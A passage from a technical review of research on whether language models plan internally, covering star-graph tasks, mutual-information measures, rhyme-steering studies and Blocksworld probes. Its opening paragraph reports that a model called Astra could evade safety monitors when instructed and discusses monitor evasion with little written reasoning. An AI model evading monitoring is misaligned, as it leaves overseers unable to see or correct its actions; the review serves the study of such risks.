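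A harmful plan may not need many steps either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. Because the company found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, it believes the risk may be largely confined to tasks that require little reasoning. Xu and colleagues make the same argument, but the range of tasks that require little written reasoning grows as models do more in each forward pass. The UK institute concluded that Astra's abilities could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model does so.

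## Measuring the planning horizon inside hidden states

The star-graph experiments estimate a model's planning horizon from the longest arm it solves, which works only if every answer requires a known number of steps. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) instead look for the horizon in the hidden states, by measuring how much information a model's computation on the prompt shares with each of its later decisions.

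### Compressing hidden states into codes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained transformers with the same architecture as the smallest GPT-3 model. For each prompt, they collected the hidden states at every position in every layer except the last. On short path-finding problems, this gives about 590,000 numbers per prompt, far too many to compare directly.

They therefore trained an autoencoder to compress these numbers into one of 256 codes, each with its own stored vector. The encoder turns the hidden states into a single vector and picks the code whose stored vector is nearest. The decoder is trained to rebuild the hidden states from that stored vector, which favours codes that keep as much information as possible. A second autoencoder, with 64 codes, compresses the last-layer hidden state from which the model picks each output token.

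Mutual information measures how much one code reveals about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes, and p(a, b) is the share of examples in which a and b occur together. Suppose that A and B can each be 0 or 1, equally often:

- If they always match, I = 1 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit.
- If they match 90 per cent of the time, I = 0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.53 bits.

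If they match only half the time, as they would by chance, I is 0. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues calculate I between the prompt's code and the code for each output token in turn. They divide each result by the largest, which gives a curve from 0 to 1. If the curve stays high for distant tokens, they take this as a sign of a long horizon.

### The case against probes

A probe may learn relationships the model does not use. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also object that a probe's error depends on how hard the target is to predict. Suppose a hidden state contains a random number X. One target is always 0, and another equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe predicts the first target perfectly even though it does not depend on X, but makes mistakes on the second, which does.

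This example is a good argument against comparing raw probe errors, but a weaker one against probes with proper controls, because a baseline that always predicts 0 would do just as well on the first target. The autoencoders are also trained, but not on the relationship that the researchers want to measure.

To check the method, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built pairs of hidden states with known mutual information. The codes ranked the pairs correctly, even when each code covered 16 unrelated prompts.

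The absolute values mean little, though, because mutual information can't exceed 6 bits with 64 codes, and compression loses different amounts of information on different tasks. A value of 0.5 on one task therefore can't be compared with 0.5 on another. Only changes within one setting are meaningful, such as the fall from the first output token to the tenth.

### A short horizon on a grammar, a long one on paths

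The first task used an artificial grammar, a set of rules that generates strings of 16 to 67 symbols. The model read the first 8 to 24 symbols and continued the string. Shared information was highest for the next symbol and fell to about a fifth of that value ten symbols later. A model with more than twice as many parameters showed the same rapid decline.

In the path-finding task, the prompt lists the edges of an undirected graph in random order. The start is always node 1 and the goal node 2. Two separate routes connect them, and either is correct. Other routes of the same length, called decoys, leave the start but end elsewhere. The correct routes have three edges in the short version and five in the long one.

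On short paths, the prompt's code shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate node than with the choice of the first. On long paths, it shared a comparatively large amount of information with all four intermediate choices. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backward from the goal, which would match the order in which some star-graph models learned their nodes.

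They then looked at problems that the model had solved and asked whether the prompt's code also contained information about the other correct route. They divided the code's mutual information with that route by its mutual information with a decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the code contains more information about the unused correct route. The last row of the table gives the accuracy of a model that picks one of the main routes at random and follows it without a mistake:

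| Training | Short paths: ratio | Accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 7.60 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Multi-token prediction | 6.29 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 0.85 |
| Random choice of route | – | 0.50 | – | 0.67 |

Both models clearly did better than this kind of guessing on short paths, but the next-token model did not on long paths. It may have learned to avoid the small side branches without having learned to identify which main route reaches the goal.

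The ratios for short paths (7.60) and long paths (1.45) come from different measures. For short paths, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed each whole route into one of 512 codes. For long paths, they calculated mutual information separately for each node and took the average. Each ratio can be meaningfully compared with 1 but not with the other, so the drop does not show that awareness of the other route fades as paths get longer.

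Multi-token training made little difference to the measured horizon. On the grammar, shared information fell slightly more slowly, and on long paths it was spread slightly more evenly over the nodes. But accuracy on long paths rose from 0.60 to 0.85. If better lookahead caused this gain, it had little effect on the measured horizon.

### Shared information without planning

The prompt determines both its hidden states and, if the model always picks its highest-scoring token, every later decision. The prompt's full hidden states therefore determine those decisions too, even if the model does no work on a step until it gets there. A lossless compression of these states would share the maximum possible information with each decision, however distant, so the shape of the curve depends on what the compression keeps.

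Both results have another explanation. In the grammar, distant symbols depend less on the beginning of the string, so shared information would fall with distance whether or not the model planned. In a path-finding problem, the edges near the goal matter for the last choices, and the code can contain information about them before the model has chosen any node.

The comparison with the decoy is more reliable because the prompt also lists the decoy's edges, so merely copying the prompt would not favour the unused correct route. However, searching a single step back from the goal would favour it, since that step leads to the last intermediate node of both correct routes and never to a decoy. The ratio can therefore exceed 1 even if the model has not compared complete routes.

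Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, but still conclude that language models plan internally. They did not test whether changing the hidden states changes the output, so their results cannot show that the model uses the shared information.

### Rhyming couplets as a test of use

Rhyming couplets allow such a test, because the first line determines the sound that must end the second. Interest in them began with an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, but the study covered only a few examples from one closed model.

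Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break after the first line, on average eight tokens before that word, did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. On ordinary text, however, probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did.

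Ma and Rui then used activation patching. One prompt's first line ended in "fright" and another's in "fear". They copied the hidden state at the line break from the second prompt into the first and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, swapping the state in layer 33 alone redirected the rhyme in 63 per cent of completions, averaged over five such pairs of prompts. When they swapped the states in all layers, the figure was 67 per cent for Gemma-3-27B and no more than 7 per cent for any other model.

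The other models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Swapping that word's states in all layers redirected 76 per cent of completions in Qwen3-32B and 75 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. In these models, the line break contains information about the rhyme because it attends to the preceding word, but later positions read that word directly. A probe or a mutual information score at the line break would suggest a plan that the model does not use.

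In Gemma-3-27B, swapping the last word's state is effective until around layer 30, after which swapping the state at the line break becomes effective instead. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Changing only the information that these heads carry from the last word to the line break produced 90 per cent of the effect of swapping the whole state. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is large.

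### Why two rhyme studies seem to disagree

A few months earlier, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *What's the Plan?* that planning is universal in language models and begins at 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 models with steering vectors. To make each vector, they averaged the hidden states for 85 first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for 85 lines with another rhyme, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They then added the vector to the hidden state of a single token in a new prompt. In most cases, the model ended the second line with the new rhyme about as often as it rhymed correctly without steering.

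The conflicting conclusions come from the position of the intervention. Maar and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if it worked at either the last word or the line break. The last word worked in every model, but the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, and Gemma-3-27B. The type of intervention does not explain the conflict. Activation patching inserts the complete state from one other prompt, while a steering vector adds what many prompts with the same rhyme have in common, but Ma and Rui found the same pattern with both.

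Successful steering at the last word is weak evidence of planning. It usually worked in the lower layers, where changing the hidden state of "fright" is much like putting a different word in the prompt. A model that attends to that word only when it generates the rhyme would respond the same way.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from the words before the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of each couplet, then had the model supply a new final word. In every model, the new word fit the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Models also recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as often as they recovered the original rhyme from normal lines. The earlier words of the line must therefore have made the rhyme more likely.

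This preparation may extend only a short distance ahead. In one example, the first line ended in "brick", and Gemma 2 9B ended the second with "every trick". Steering made "sun and rain" the more likely ending, so the two versions first differed just before the rhyming word. In four couplets that Maar and colleagues examined, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. These heads usually affected word choice only towards the end of the line.

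### Distance and model size in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit (backward planning).

The simplest test requires the model to anticipate the word after the next one. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because "accountant" comes next. Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Accuracy on words that need "an" rose with model size, and of the models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80 per cent.

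In another test, the prompt said that there were five dogs and that four of them went away. Small models calculated the answer correctly but wrote "there are 1 dog", because they chose the verb before taking the number into account.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break down an MLP's output into features that each represent roughly one concept. Features for "accountant" were already active before the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an". Switching such features off made the models less likely to choose "an". Making them five times as strong on examples that a model had got wrong made the correct article much more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they had part of the mechanism even though they often failed. Neither change had much effect on words that need the more common "a".

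Couplets gave a less favourable result. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen steered the models towards a new rhyme by weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for the new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhyming. But with steering still on, they were no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the line they had written under steering than from the original line, so the words in between did not help to set it up.

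The models usually seem to retrieve the rhyme late. Features that indicate the approaching end of a line become active partway through the second line and make the model attend back to the end of the first. Hanna and Ameisen found a few exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in a model with 14 billion parameters.

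Maar and colleagues did find preparation for the rhyme in Qwen3 models, but their test is more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's. They removed the first line, so the wording of the second was the only clue to the rhyme, whereas Hanna and Ameisen supplied the rhyme directly through steering. Slight preparation in the last few words would fit both results.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested directly whether information about a distant word affects the output. They had models continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. Probes could often predict which of four animals would appear from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, especially in Llama-3-8B. They then replaced the states at that position, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the animal from the other prompt appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of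 cases. The information the probes found therefore had little effect on the choice of animal, at least at that position.

### The horizon during written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can leave later steps for later tokens. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* examines how early the final answer becomes decodable while the model reasons. In one of its tasks, Parity, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The whole list is in the prompt, so the model could in principle compute the answer before it starts to write.

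The researchers studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on their tasks. They applied a probe each time the model finished counting a digit. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 0.94 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in the smaller model. In another task, the model had to determine whether two nodes lie on the same cycle of a graph. The answer became decodable only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

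Upcoming words were somewhat easier to predict. In the smaller model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell for later tokens. Accuracy stayed higher on Parity and the cycle task, but the written reasoning for those tasks follows a fixed pattern, so later tokens are predictable without much planning.

On questions about common knowledge, probes could often identify the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. These early signals were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning, so the researchers interpret them as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of completed internal reasoning.

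All of this evidence comes from probes, not interventions. On Parity, the same probe could read the answer one digit later, so a simple explanation for its earlier failure is that the model had not yet computed the answer. The model might instead have encoded it in a form the probe could not read, but this explanation is less simple.

The experiment measures how far ahead models look when they can write out their steps, which may be less far than they are able to look. A model that is about to count the next digit in its text gains little from counting it internally first. A horizon of about one step on Parity is therefore compatible with the longer horizons on star graphs, where models had to answer immediately.

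## Future moves inside Llama-2 and Vicuna on Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and solving it takes several moves that depend on one another. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves in the hidden states of Llama-2 and Vicuna as the models solved the puzzle. Probes could predict later moves from early hidden states, and Men and colleagues concluded that the models look ahead. Their results don't establish this, because much of what the probes predicted can be inferred from the prompt.

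### The rules and a worked example

*PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, gives the usual rules of Blocksworld. The player holds one block at a time and can pick up only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it. The player then puts the block on the table or on another clear block.

An example from Men and colleagues has six blocks and room for four piles:

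- Start: black; white on gray on red on blue; green; one empty space
- Goal: gray on black; red on blue; green; white

Gray has to go onto black, but white is on top of it. The shortest plan therefore has four steps: pick up white, put it on the table, pick up gray, stack it on black. Red is already on blue, and green stays where it is.

A solver can find this plan with a simple rule, which is to choose a block that must move, clear away whatever sits on it, and put it where it belongs. The rule involves no search because it never compares one sequence of moves with another. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes a summary of a Gemini model's reasoning on a problem with 50 blocks. The model follows much the same procedure, tracing which blocks are on top of the one it needs and unstacking them.

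### When simple rules miss the shortest plan

The rule can put a block in place too early. Suppose c sits on a, b stands alone, and the goal is a on b and b on c. If the player starts with a, the rule moves c to the table and a onto b. Then a has to come off so that b can go onto c, and a has to go back onto b. The plan takes five moves instead of three, counting each pick-up and its placement together as one move.

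Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, avoid this mistake by stacking a block only on one that is already in its final position. Their improved rule moves c to the table, b onto c and a onto b.

Even the improved rule can run into a deadlock, in which blocks stand in the way of their own or each other's final positions. Here is one of Gupta and Nau's examples:

- Start: a on b on c; d on e
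- Goal: a on e on b; d on c

Block a belongs on e, which is still under d, and d belongs on c, which is still under a and b. Either a or d therefore has to go to the table temporarily. If a goes first, the plan takes five moves: a to the table, b to the table, d onto c, e onto b, a onto e. If d goes first, a still has to go to the table, and the plan takes six moves.

Picking the move that resolves the most deadlocks doesn't always lead to the shortest plan. In a larger example, putting one block on the table resolves three deadlocks, more than any other first move. But every plan that includes this move takes at least 16 moves, while the problem can be solved in 15.

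Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every large problem. Finding some plan is easy, since one can put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal piles from the bottom up. Deadlocks cause all of the difficulty in finding a shortest plan. The improved rule always finds one when there are no deadlocks, and otherwise needs at most twice as many moves as necessary. Finding a shortest plan is still NP-hard when the table has room for only a limited number of piles.

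This result has little bearing on the problems that Men and colleagues used, which take at most three block moves. With four piles, there are never more than 12 possible moves, so there are at most 12³ = 1,728 sequences of three. Their test set also contains only problems with a single shortest plan. This excludes the simplest deadlock, in which two blocks have to trade places, because moving either block to the table first gives a shortest plan. So most of the test problems probably don't require comparing plans. The rule may still fail on some problems because all four spaces on the table are taken, and Men and colleagues do not report how many it would solve.

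### Plans with blanks to fill in

Men and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, two open-weight models with 7 billion parameters each, on 567 problems with four to six blocks. The plans had two, four or six steps. Picking up a block and putting it down count as separate steps, so a six-step plan has three block moves.

The models filled in only the missing colour or the word "table" at each step of a plan. The prompt supplied the rest of the wording, such as "pick-up" or "stack gray on-top-of". Because of teacher forcing, the models also saw the correct answers to all earlier steps, so a mistake at one step did not affect the next. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, object that this format significantly simplifies planning by turning it into a classification problem.

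The format makes the stacking steps especially easy because the prompt already names the block in the player's hand. The model can often find the answer by looking up that block in the goal. In the example, "stack gray on-top-of" and "gray on black" are enough to answer step 4.

On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six steps, Llama-2 filled in every blank correctly 61 per cent of the time and Vicuna 63 per cent. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, Llama-2's score would correspond to about 92 per cent accuracy per blank. Men and colleagues then examined what happened inside the models on 400 of the solved problems.

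### Attention supplies the answer

The researchers began at the last token before each blank, where the model has to produce its answer. At every layer, they separately converted the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP into token scores, using the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer. They then counted how often the highest-scoring token was the model's final answer.

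The attention output matched the answer more often than the MLP output did. The difference was large between layers 15 and 20, where the model's answer becomes stable. This suggests that attention brings the answer to the last position from elsewhere in the prompt. The MLPs may still contribute, because they may hold information in a form that the final matrix can't decode.

To find out where the answer comes from, Men and colleagues estimated the importance of each attention link:

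importance = | Σ over heads (attention weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight) |

The gradient measures how much a small change in the weight would change the model's error. A link therefore scores high if the model attends strongly to a token and the answer is sensitive to that attention. The score for each part of the prompt is the average over its tokens.

The goal mattered strongly at all six steps, and recent steps mattered more than early ones. At step 5, the model drew more on steps 3 and 4 than on steps 1 and 2. The clearing rule needs this information because the goal shows where blocks belong and the latest steps help show which block is now on top. Lookahead would need the same information, so these results fit both explanations.

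### Predicting step 6 at step 1

The main evidence for lookahead comes from probes. For each layer and each part of the prompt, Men and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the answers to all six steps. They trained the probes on 320 of the solved problems and tested them on 80.

The best linear probe predicted the answer to step 6 from Llama-2's hidden states at step 1 with an accuracy of 0.51. Accuracy at step 1 was lower for more distant steps. For any given future step, accuracy rose as the model got closer to it. Men and colleagues interpret this as lookahead that becomes less reliable with distance.

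Step 6 is a stacking step, so its answer is whatever the last block to move lands on, not the moved block itself. Guessing among six colours would be right about one time in six, or 0.17. An accuracy of 0.51 on 80 test problems means about 41 correct predictions, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. The figure is also somewhat too high because it is the best result from many probes. Neither the margin of error nor this selection could explain the gap between 0.17 and 0.51.

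The small training set is more likely to have made the probes miss information in the hidden states than detect information that isn't there. Each hidden state in these models has 4,096 numbers, and 320 examples are few for learning which of them matter. A probe that only memorised its training problems would do badly on new ones.

The more serious objection is that one in six is the wrong baseline. Take the same start as before, but with a goal that requires six steps:

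- Start: black; white on gray on red on blue; green; one empty space
- Goal: gray on black; red on green; white; blue

The six answers are white, table, gray, black, red, and green. The last move of a shortest plan puts a block in its final position, so the answer to step 6 must be the table or a block that has another block directly on top of it in the goal. In this goal, only the black and green blocks do. Someone who saw only the goal and guessed between these two would be right half the time, about as often as the probe.

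Gray starts above red, so red moves after gray and green is the last answer. A probe could combine these facts even if the model had not worked out how the blocks stand after the first or second move.

Six blocks in four piles form two such pairs, and six blocks in three piles form three. Some pairs may already exist at the start, which narrows the choice further. In the original four-step example, gray on black is the only new pair, so the start and the goal together reveal the last answer. The answer can also be the table, but a baseline near one half is still plausible for some problems, and Men and colleagues report no baseline of this kind. This calculation doesn't prove that the probes relied on such clues.

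Teacher forcing could also explain why accuracy rises as a step gets closer. The prompt then contains more of the solution, which makes the step easier to predict whether or not the model has planned anything. In the longer example, white, gray and black have appeared in the prompt by step 5, and red appears in step 5 itself. The goal contains "red on green", so a single lookup gives the answer to step 6.

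### Why a model might hold information about later steps

Even if the probes found more than could be inferred from the prompt's wording, the model might not have used that information to choose its first move. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why hidden states can help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes features for use at later tokens, even though they don't help predict the next one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features most useful for the next token also happen to help with later ones. Experiments with small models such as GPT-2 pointed mostly to breadcrumbs, while larger models showed a meaningful amount of pre-caching.

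Breadcrumbs are plausible in Blocksworld. To pick up white at step 1, the model has to detect that gray is in the wrong place, and it may do so by finding "gray on black" in the goal. That would also make black, the answer to step 4, available at step 1.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe a further possibility they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so a feature learned for use at one position can also appear at positions where it has no use. Fine-tuning on step 6 teaches a Blocksworld model to find the goal pairs that are still missing. The same weights also run at step 1, so the model may find those pairs there too.

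Pre-caching would be more interesting than either of these, because the model would be preparing for a later step. But it would count as lookahead only if the information about the later step affected the choice at step 1.

### Hiding the earlier steps

Men and colleagues also tried to obtain causal evidence. At each step, they masked the colours in all previous steps and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They then made the colour in one previous step visible again:

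impact of step i on step t = p(correct answer at t, only step i visible) − p(correct answer at t, all previous steps masked)

In Vicuna, making step 2 visible raised the probability of the correct answer at step 6 by 0.24. For step 5, the most helpful single step was step 3, which raised the probability by 0.46. Men and colleagues conclude that the models are not greedy, arguing that a greedy model, which considers only its next action, would have stored nothing at an early step that could help with a later one.

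But a greedy model also needs the earlier steps. The prompt gives only the starting arrangement of the blocks, so the model has to work out the current one from the past moves. In the six-step example, it should pick up red at step 5. Without access to any previous answers, white still appears to be on top of the pile. Once step 3 is visible, the model can infer that gray has moved and that red comes next. The probability of red should therefore rise, even if the model computed only the gray move at step 3.

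The models may depend heavily on this record. Men and colleagues also trained probes to predict the current position of every block, but the probes became less accurate at later steps. Emami and colleagues likewise had trouble decoding which block sat on which in a fine-tuned Gemma model.

Another problem with the masking experiment is that it measures how earlier steps affect a later choice, whereas lookahead requires information about later steps to affect an earlier choice. A model that chose each step without looking ahead would still need information about which steps were already done.

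Men and colleagues masked the colours by setting the masked tokens' keys, the vectors a head uses to compute its attention scores, to zero, which adds some uncertainty. This gives those tokens a score of 0, but attention weights depend on the exponential of the score, and e⁰ = 1, so the head still copies something from them. If the other tokens have scores of −2, a masked token gets about seven times as much attention as each of them. The usual way to remove a token is to set its score to minus infinity. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from undoing a disturbance that the masking caused.

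A cleaner experiment would replace the history with an updated start. After four steps of the longer example, the piles are white alone, gray on black, red on blue, and green alone. An experimenter could present this arrangement as the start of a new two-step problem with the same goal. A greedy model should do as well as before, because it doesn't need the history. If the tested model did worse, it might have stored part of a plan at the earlier steps. But the experimenter would first have to rule out that it handles two-step prompts badly, since the training set contained only seven of them.

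### Baselines from later studies

The most direct test of the probes would be to compare them with a text-only baseline, a second predictor trained on the starting piles, the goal and the steps so far, but not on the model's hidden states. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for stories in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, which cites the Blocksworld study. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict the type of coming events, such as a change in a relationship between characters.

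For at least the next four events, the probes predicted the event type better than a baseline based on each type's overall frequency. But they beat both of the main text-only predictors only for the next event. Jung and colleagues caution that a better text-only predictor might match the probes on that event too.

Bush and colleagues used a similar baseline for their Sokoban network. Probes for the action the network would take one to ten moves later did only slightly better than probes given just the board. The researchers concluded that the network does not plan by listing its future actions in order, although their other experiments show that it plans where to push each box. Probing for the sixth action can therefore miss a real plan, and it can also appear to find one when the prompt reveals the answer.

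Another control is to hold constant a clue that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning. Its control probes train on labels shuffled only among states from the same position, so position can't explain the difference between the real probes and the controls. In Blocksworld, the experimenter could use many problems with the same goal but different starting piles and last moves. A probe that had only learned to read the goal would then do no better than always predicting the most common last move.

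### Mistakes and interventions

Men and colleagues analysed only problems that the models had solved. The model's later answers in these problems are always correct, so a probe can't distinguish the model's own plan from a property of the problem. Problems where the model makes a mistake could separate the two. If a probe at step 1 predicted the wrong colour that the model would later choose, and a text-only predictor did not, this would be much better evidence of a plan. The unsolved problems would also show whether early information about later steps is related to success.

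*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined such mistakes in a different task. Three language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters had to navigate a five-by-five grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells. Linear probes predicted how far each move would leave the model from the goal, given the obstacles it had discovered so far. The probes ranked the moves correctly even where a detour was necessary and straight-line reasoning would have failed.

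However, in 34 to 58 per cent of the situations tested, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose another. The probes might also have derived some of the distances themselves, since the map of known obstacles was decodable too. Either way, a successful probe did not mean that the model had based its choice on the information the probe decoded.

Luo and colleagues then changed the hidden states along the directions their probes had learned, but this had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. They got better results by measuring how hidden states shift when a move's value changes, for instance because a cell is blocked instead of free, and adding that shift to the hidden state. Guided by the probe, this method raised the average reward of a 32-billion-parameter model on a simulated shopping task from 0.358 to 0.452.

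In Blocksworld, the equivalent experiment would change what the model represents about step 6 while it is filling in step 1. If the model chooses its first move based on what comes later in the plan, the intervention should sometimes change that move. If it follows the clearing rule, the intervention should change only the later answer, or nothing. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on the models that Men and colleagues studied.

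The experiment would also need problems in which the first move depends on later ones. When the white block sits on a block that has to move, the white block must move first, so a model can get step 1 right without using steps 3 to 6. Gupta and Nau's deadlocks would be a better test, especially those like their 15-move problem, in which the move that looks best at first makes the plan longer.

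## Whether Blocksworld planners track states or follow rules of thumb

A planner can look ahead in Blocksworld by working out how the blocks would stand after each move in a sequence and comparing the results. This requires knowing what each move does. A rule of thumb, such as clearing whatever sits on the block that has to move, requires much less. Emami and colleagues examined whether models that plan well also represent the effects of moves. They had Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters, write whole plans instead of filling in blanks.

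### Three kinds of training plans

Emami and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the model on three kinds of plans, all for puzzles with three to five blocks:

- Random walks start from some arrangement, make two to five random legal moves and treat the result as the goal.
- Cycle-free walks also move at random but never return to an arrangement they have already visited.
- Near-optimal plans come from Fast Downward, a standard planning program.

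Each set had about 22,000 plans. The researchers did the same for Logistics, a puzzle in which an aeroplane delivers packages. On 166 new problems of familiar size, the models reached the goal about 99 per cent of the time.

This score doesn't show how the models plan, because a model could have solved the test problems with stored distances between states, as on a memorised graph. Three, four and five blocks allow 22, 125 and 866 different states, counting those in which the arm holds a block. The total, 1,013, is exactly the number of different goals in the random-walk data before the researchers trimmed it. The test problems were therefore mostly new pairings of familiar states.

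### Legal moves are easier to decode than the piles

To test for an internal model of the puzzle, Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random point and listed every next move, legal or not. They appended each move to the plan and used a linear probe to predict, from the hidden states at the move's tokens, whether the move was legal. From the middle layers on, the probes had F1 scores of nearly 1, although the models had been trained only on legal moves.

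Other probes were trained to decode the state of the puzzle. With five blocks, the state consists of 36 true-or-false facts: whether the arm is empty, whether each block is clear, on the table or in the arm, and whether each block sits on each of the others. The probe for whether the arm is empty was perfect, but the probes for which block sits on which did poorly. Emami and colleagues point out that the arm is empty about half the time, whereas one particular block rarely sits on another particular block, so those probes have few positive examples to learn from.

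The two results conflict less than they appear to. Unstacking a from b is legal only if a is on b, so a nearly perfect legality probe implies that the model encodes this relation for the two blocks named in the move. It may check the relation when it processes the move, without tracking how all the blocks are arranged. Simulation would require the same check for moves not yet written, which these probes do not test.

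The researchers also compared the probabilities that the models gave to each possible next move. The table shows the percentage of test plans in which every legal move ranked above every illegal one:

| Training plans | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80 | 82 |
| Cycle-free walks | 36 | 33 |
| Near-optimal plans | 9 | 4 |

The low scores are weak evidence against an internal model. Suppose a, b and c are on the table and the goal is to put a on b. A model trained on good plans will put nearly all its probability on picking up a. Picking up c is also legal, while stacking a on b is illegal because the arm is empty. Neither is the next step of a good plan, so training doesn't teach the model to rank the legal move above the illegal one. Random walks contain every legal move equally often, so they teach this ranking directly. Cycle-free walks leave out legal moves that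 lead back to earlier states, and Emami and colleagues also suggest this is why models trained on them score lower.

### What happens with more blocks

The rules of Blocksworld are the same for ten blocks as for five, so larger puzzles are a better test of whether a model has learned them. Emami and colleagues used 261 problems with six to ten blocks. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs:

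| Training plans | Goal reached, 6 blocks | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | All moves legal, 6 blocks | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 58 |
| Cycle-free walks | 53 | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 53 | 4 |
| Near-optimal plans | 59 | 31 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 64 | 10 |

The difference between 53 and 59 per cent means little, because the runs with near-optimal plans varied widely.

The models trained on random walks usually made legal moves but never reached the goal. Learning which moves are legal is evidently not enough for planning. But these models were trained only on very short plans, so they may have learned to stop too early.

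The other models' failures at six blocks, by contrast, seem mostly to have involved an illegal move, since these models produced about as many fully legal plans as plans that reached the goal. Yet the legality probes stayed accurate on the larger puzzles. The probes read hidden states at the tokens of a move already in the prompt, so a model might represent a move as illegal only after writing it, when it is too late to avoid.

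If a model could track any number of blocks and apply the clearing rule, its performance should not have collapsed this quickly. The results are more consistent with models that partly know the rules and choose moves in a way that depends on the size of the training puzzles. But longer plans offer more chances for a mistake, so the collapse does not prove that the models track nothing.

### Knowing a move's effect and using it

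Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information that the probes found. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports such a test in a grid world. The researchers moved either the agent or the goal and patched hidden states between the two versions of the grid in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while patching all layers always did. Replacing every layer at a position is much like replacing the input there, so the experiment does not show where or whether the model works out a route.

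Simulation also requires more than knowing single moves. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 11 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning puzzles. Their statistical model of the answers assumes two abilities:

p(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Each θ is a model's ability, each b is a question's difficulty for that ability, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. This version balanced fit and simplicity better than one with a single ability.

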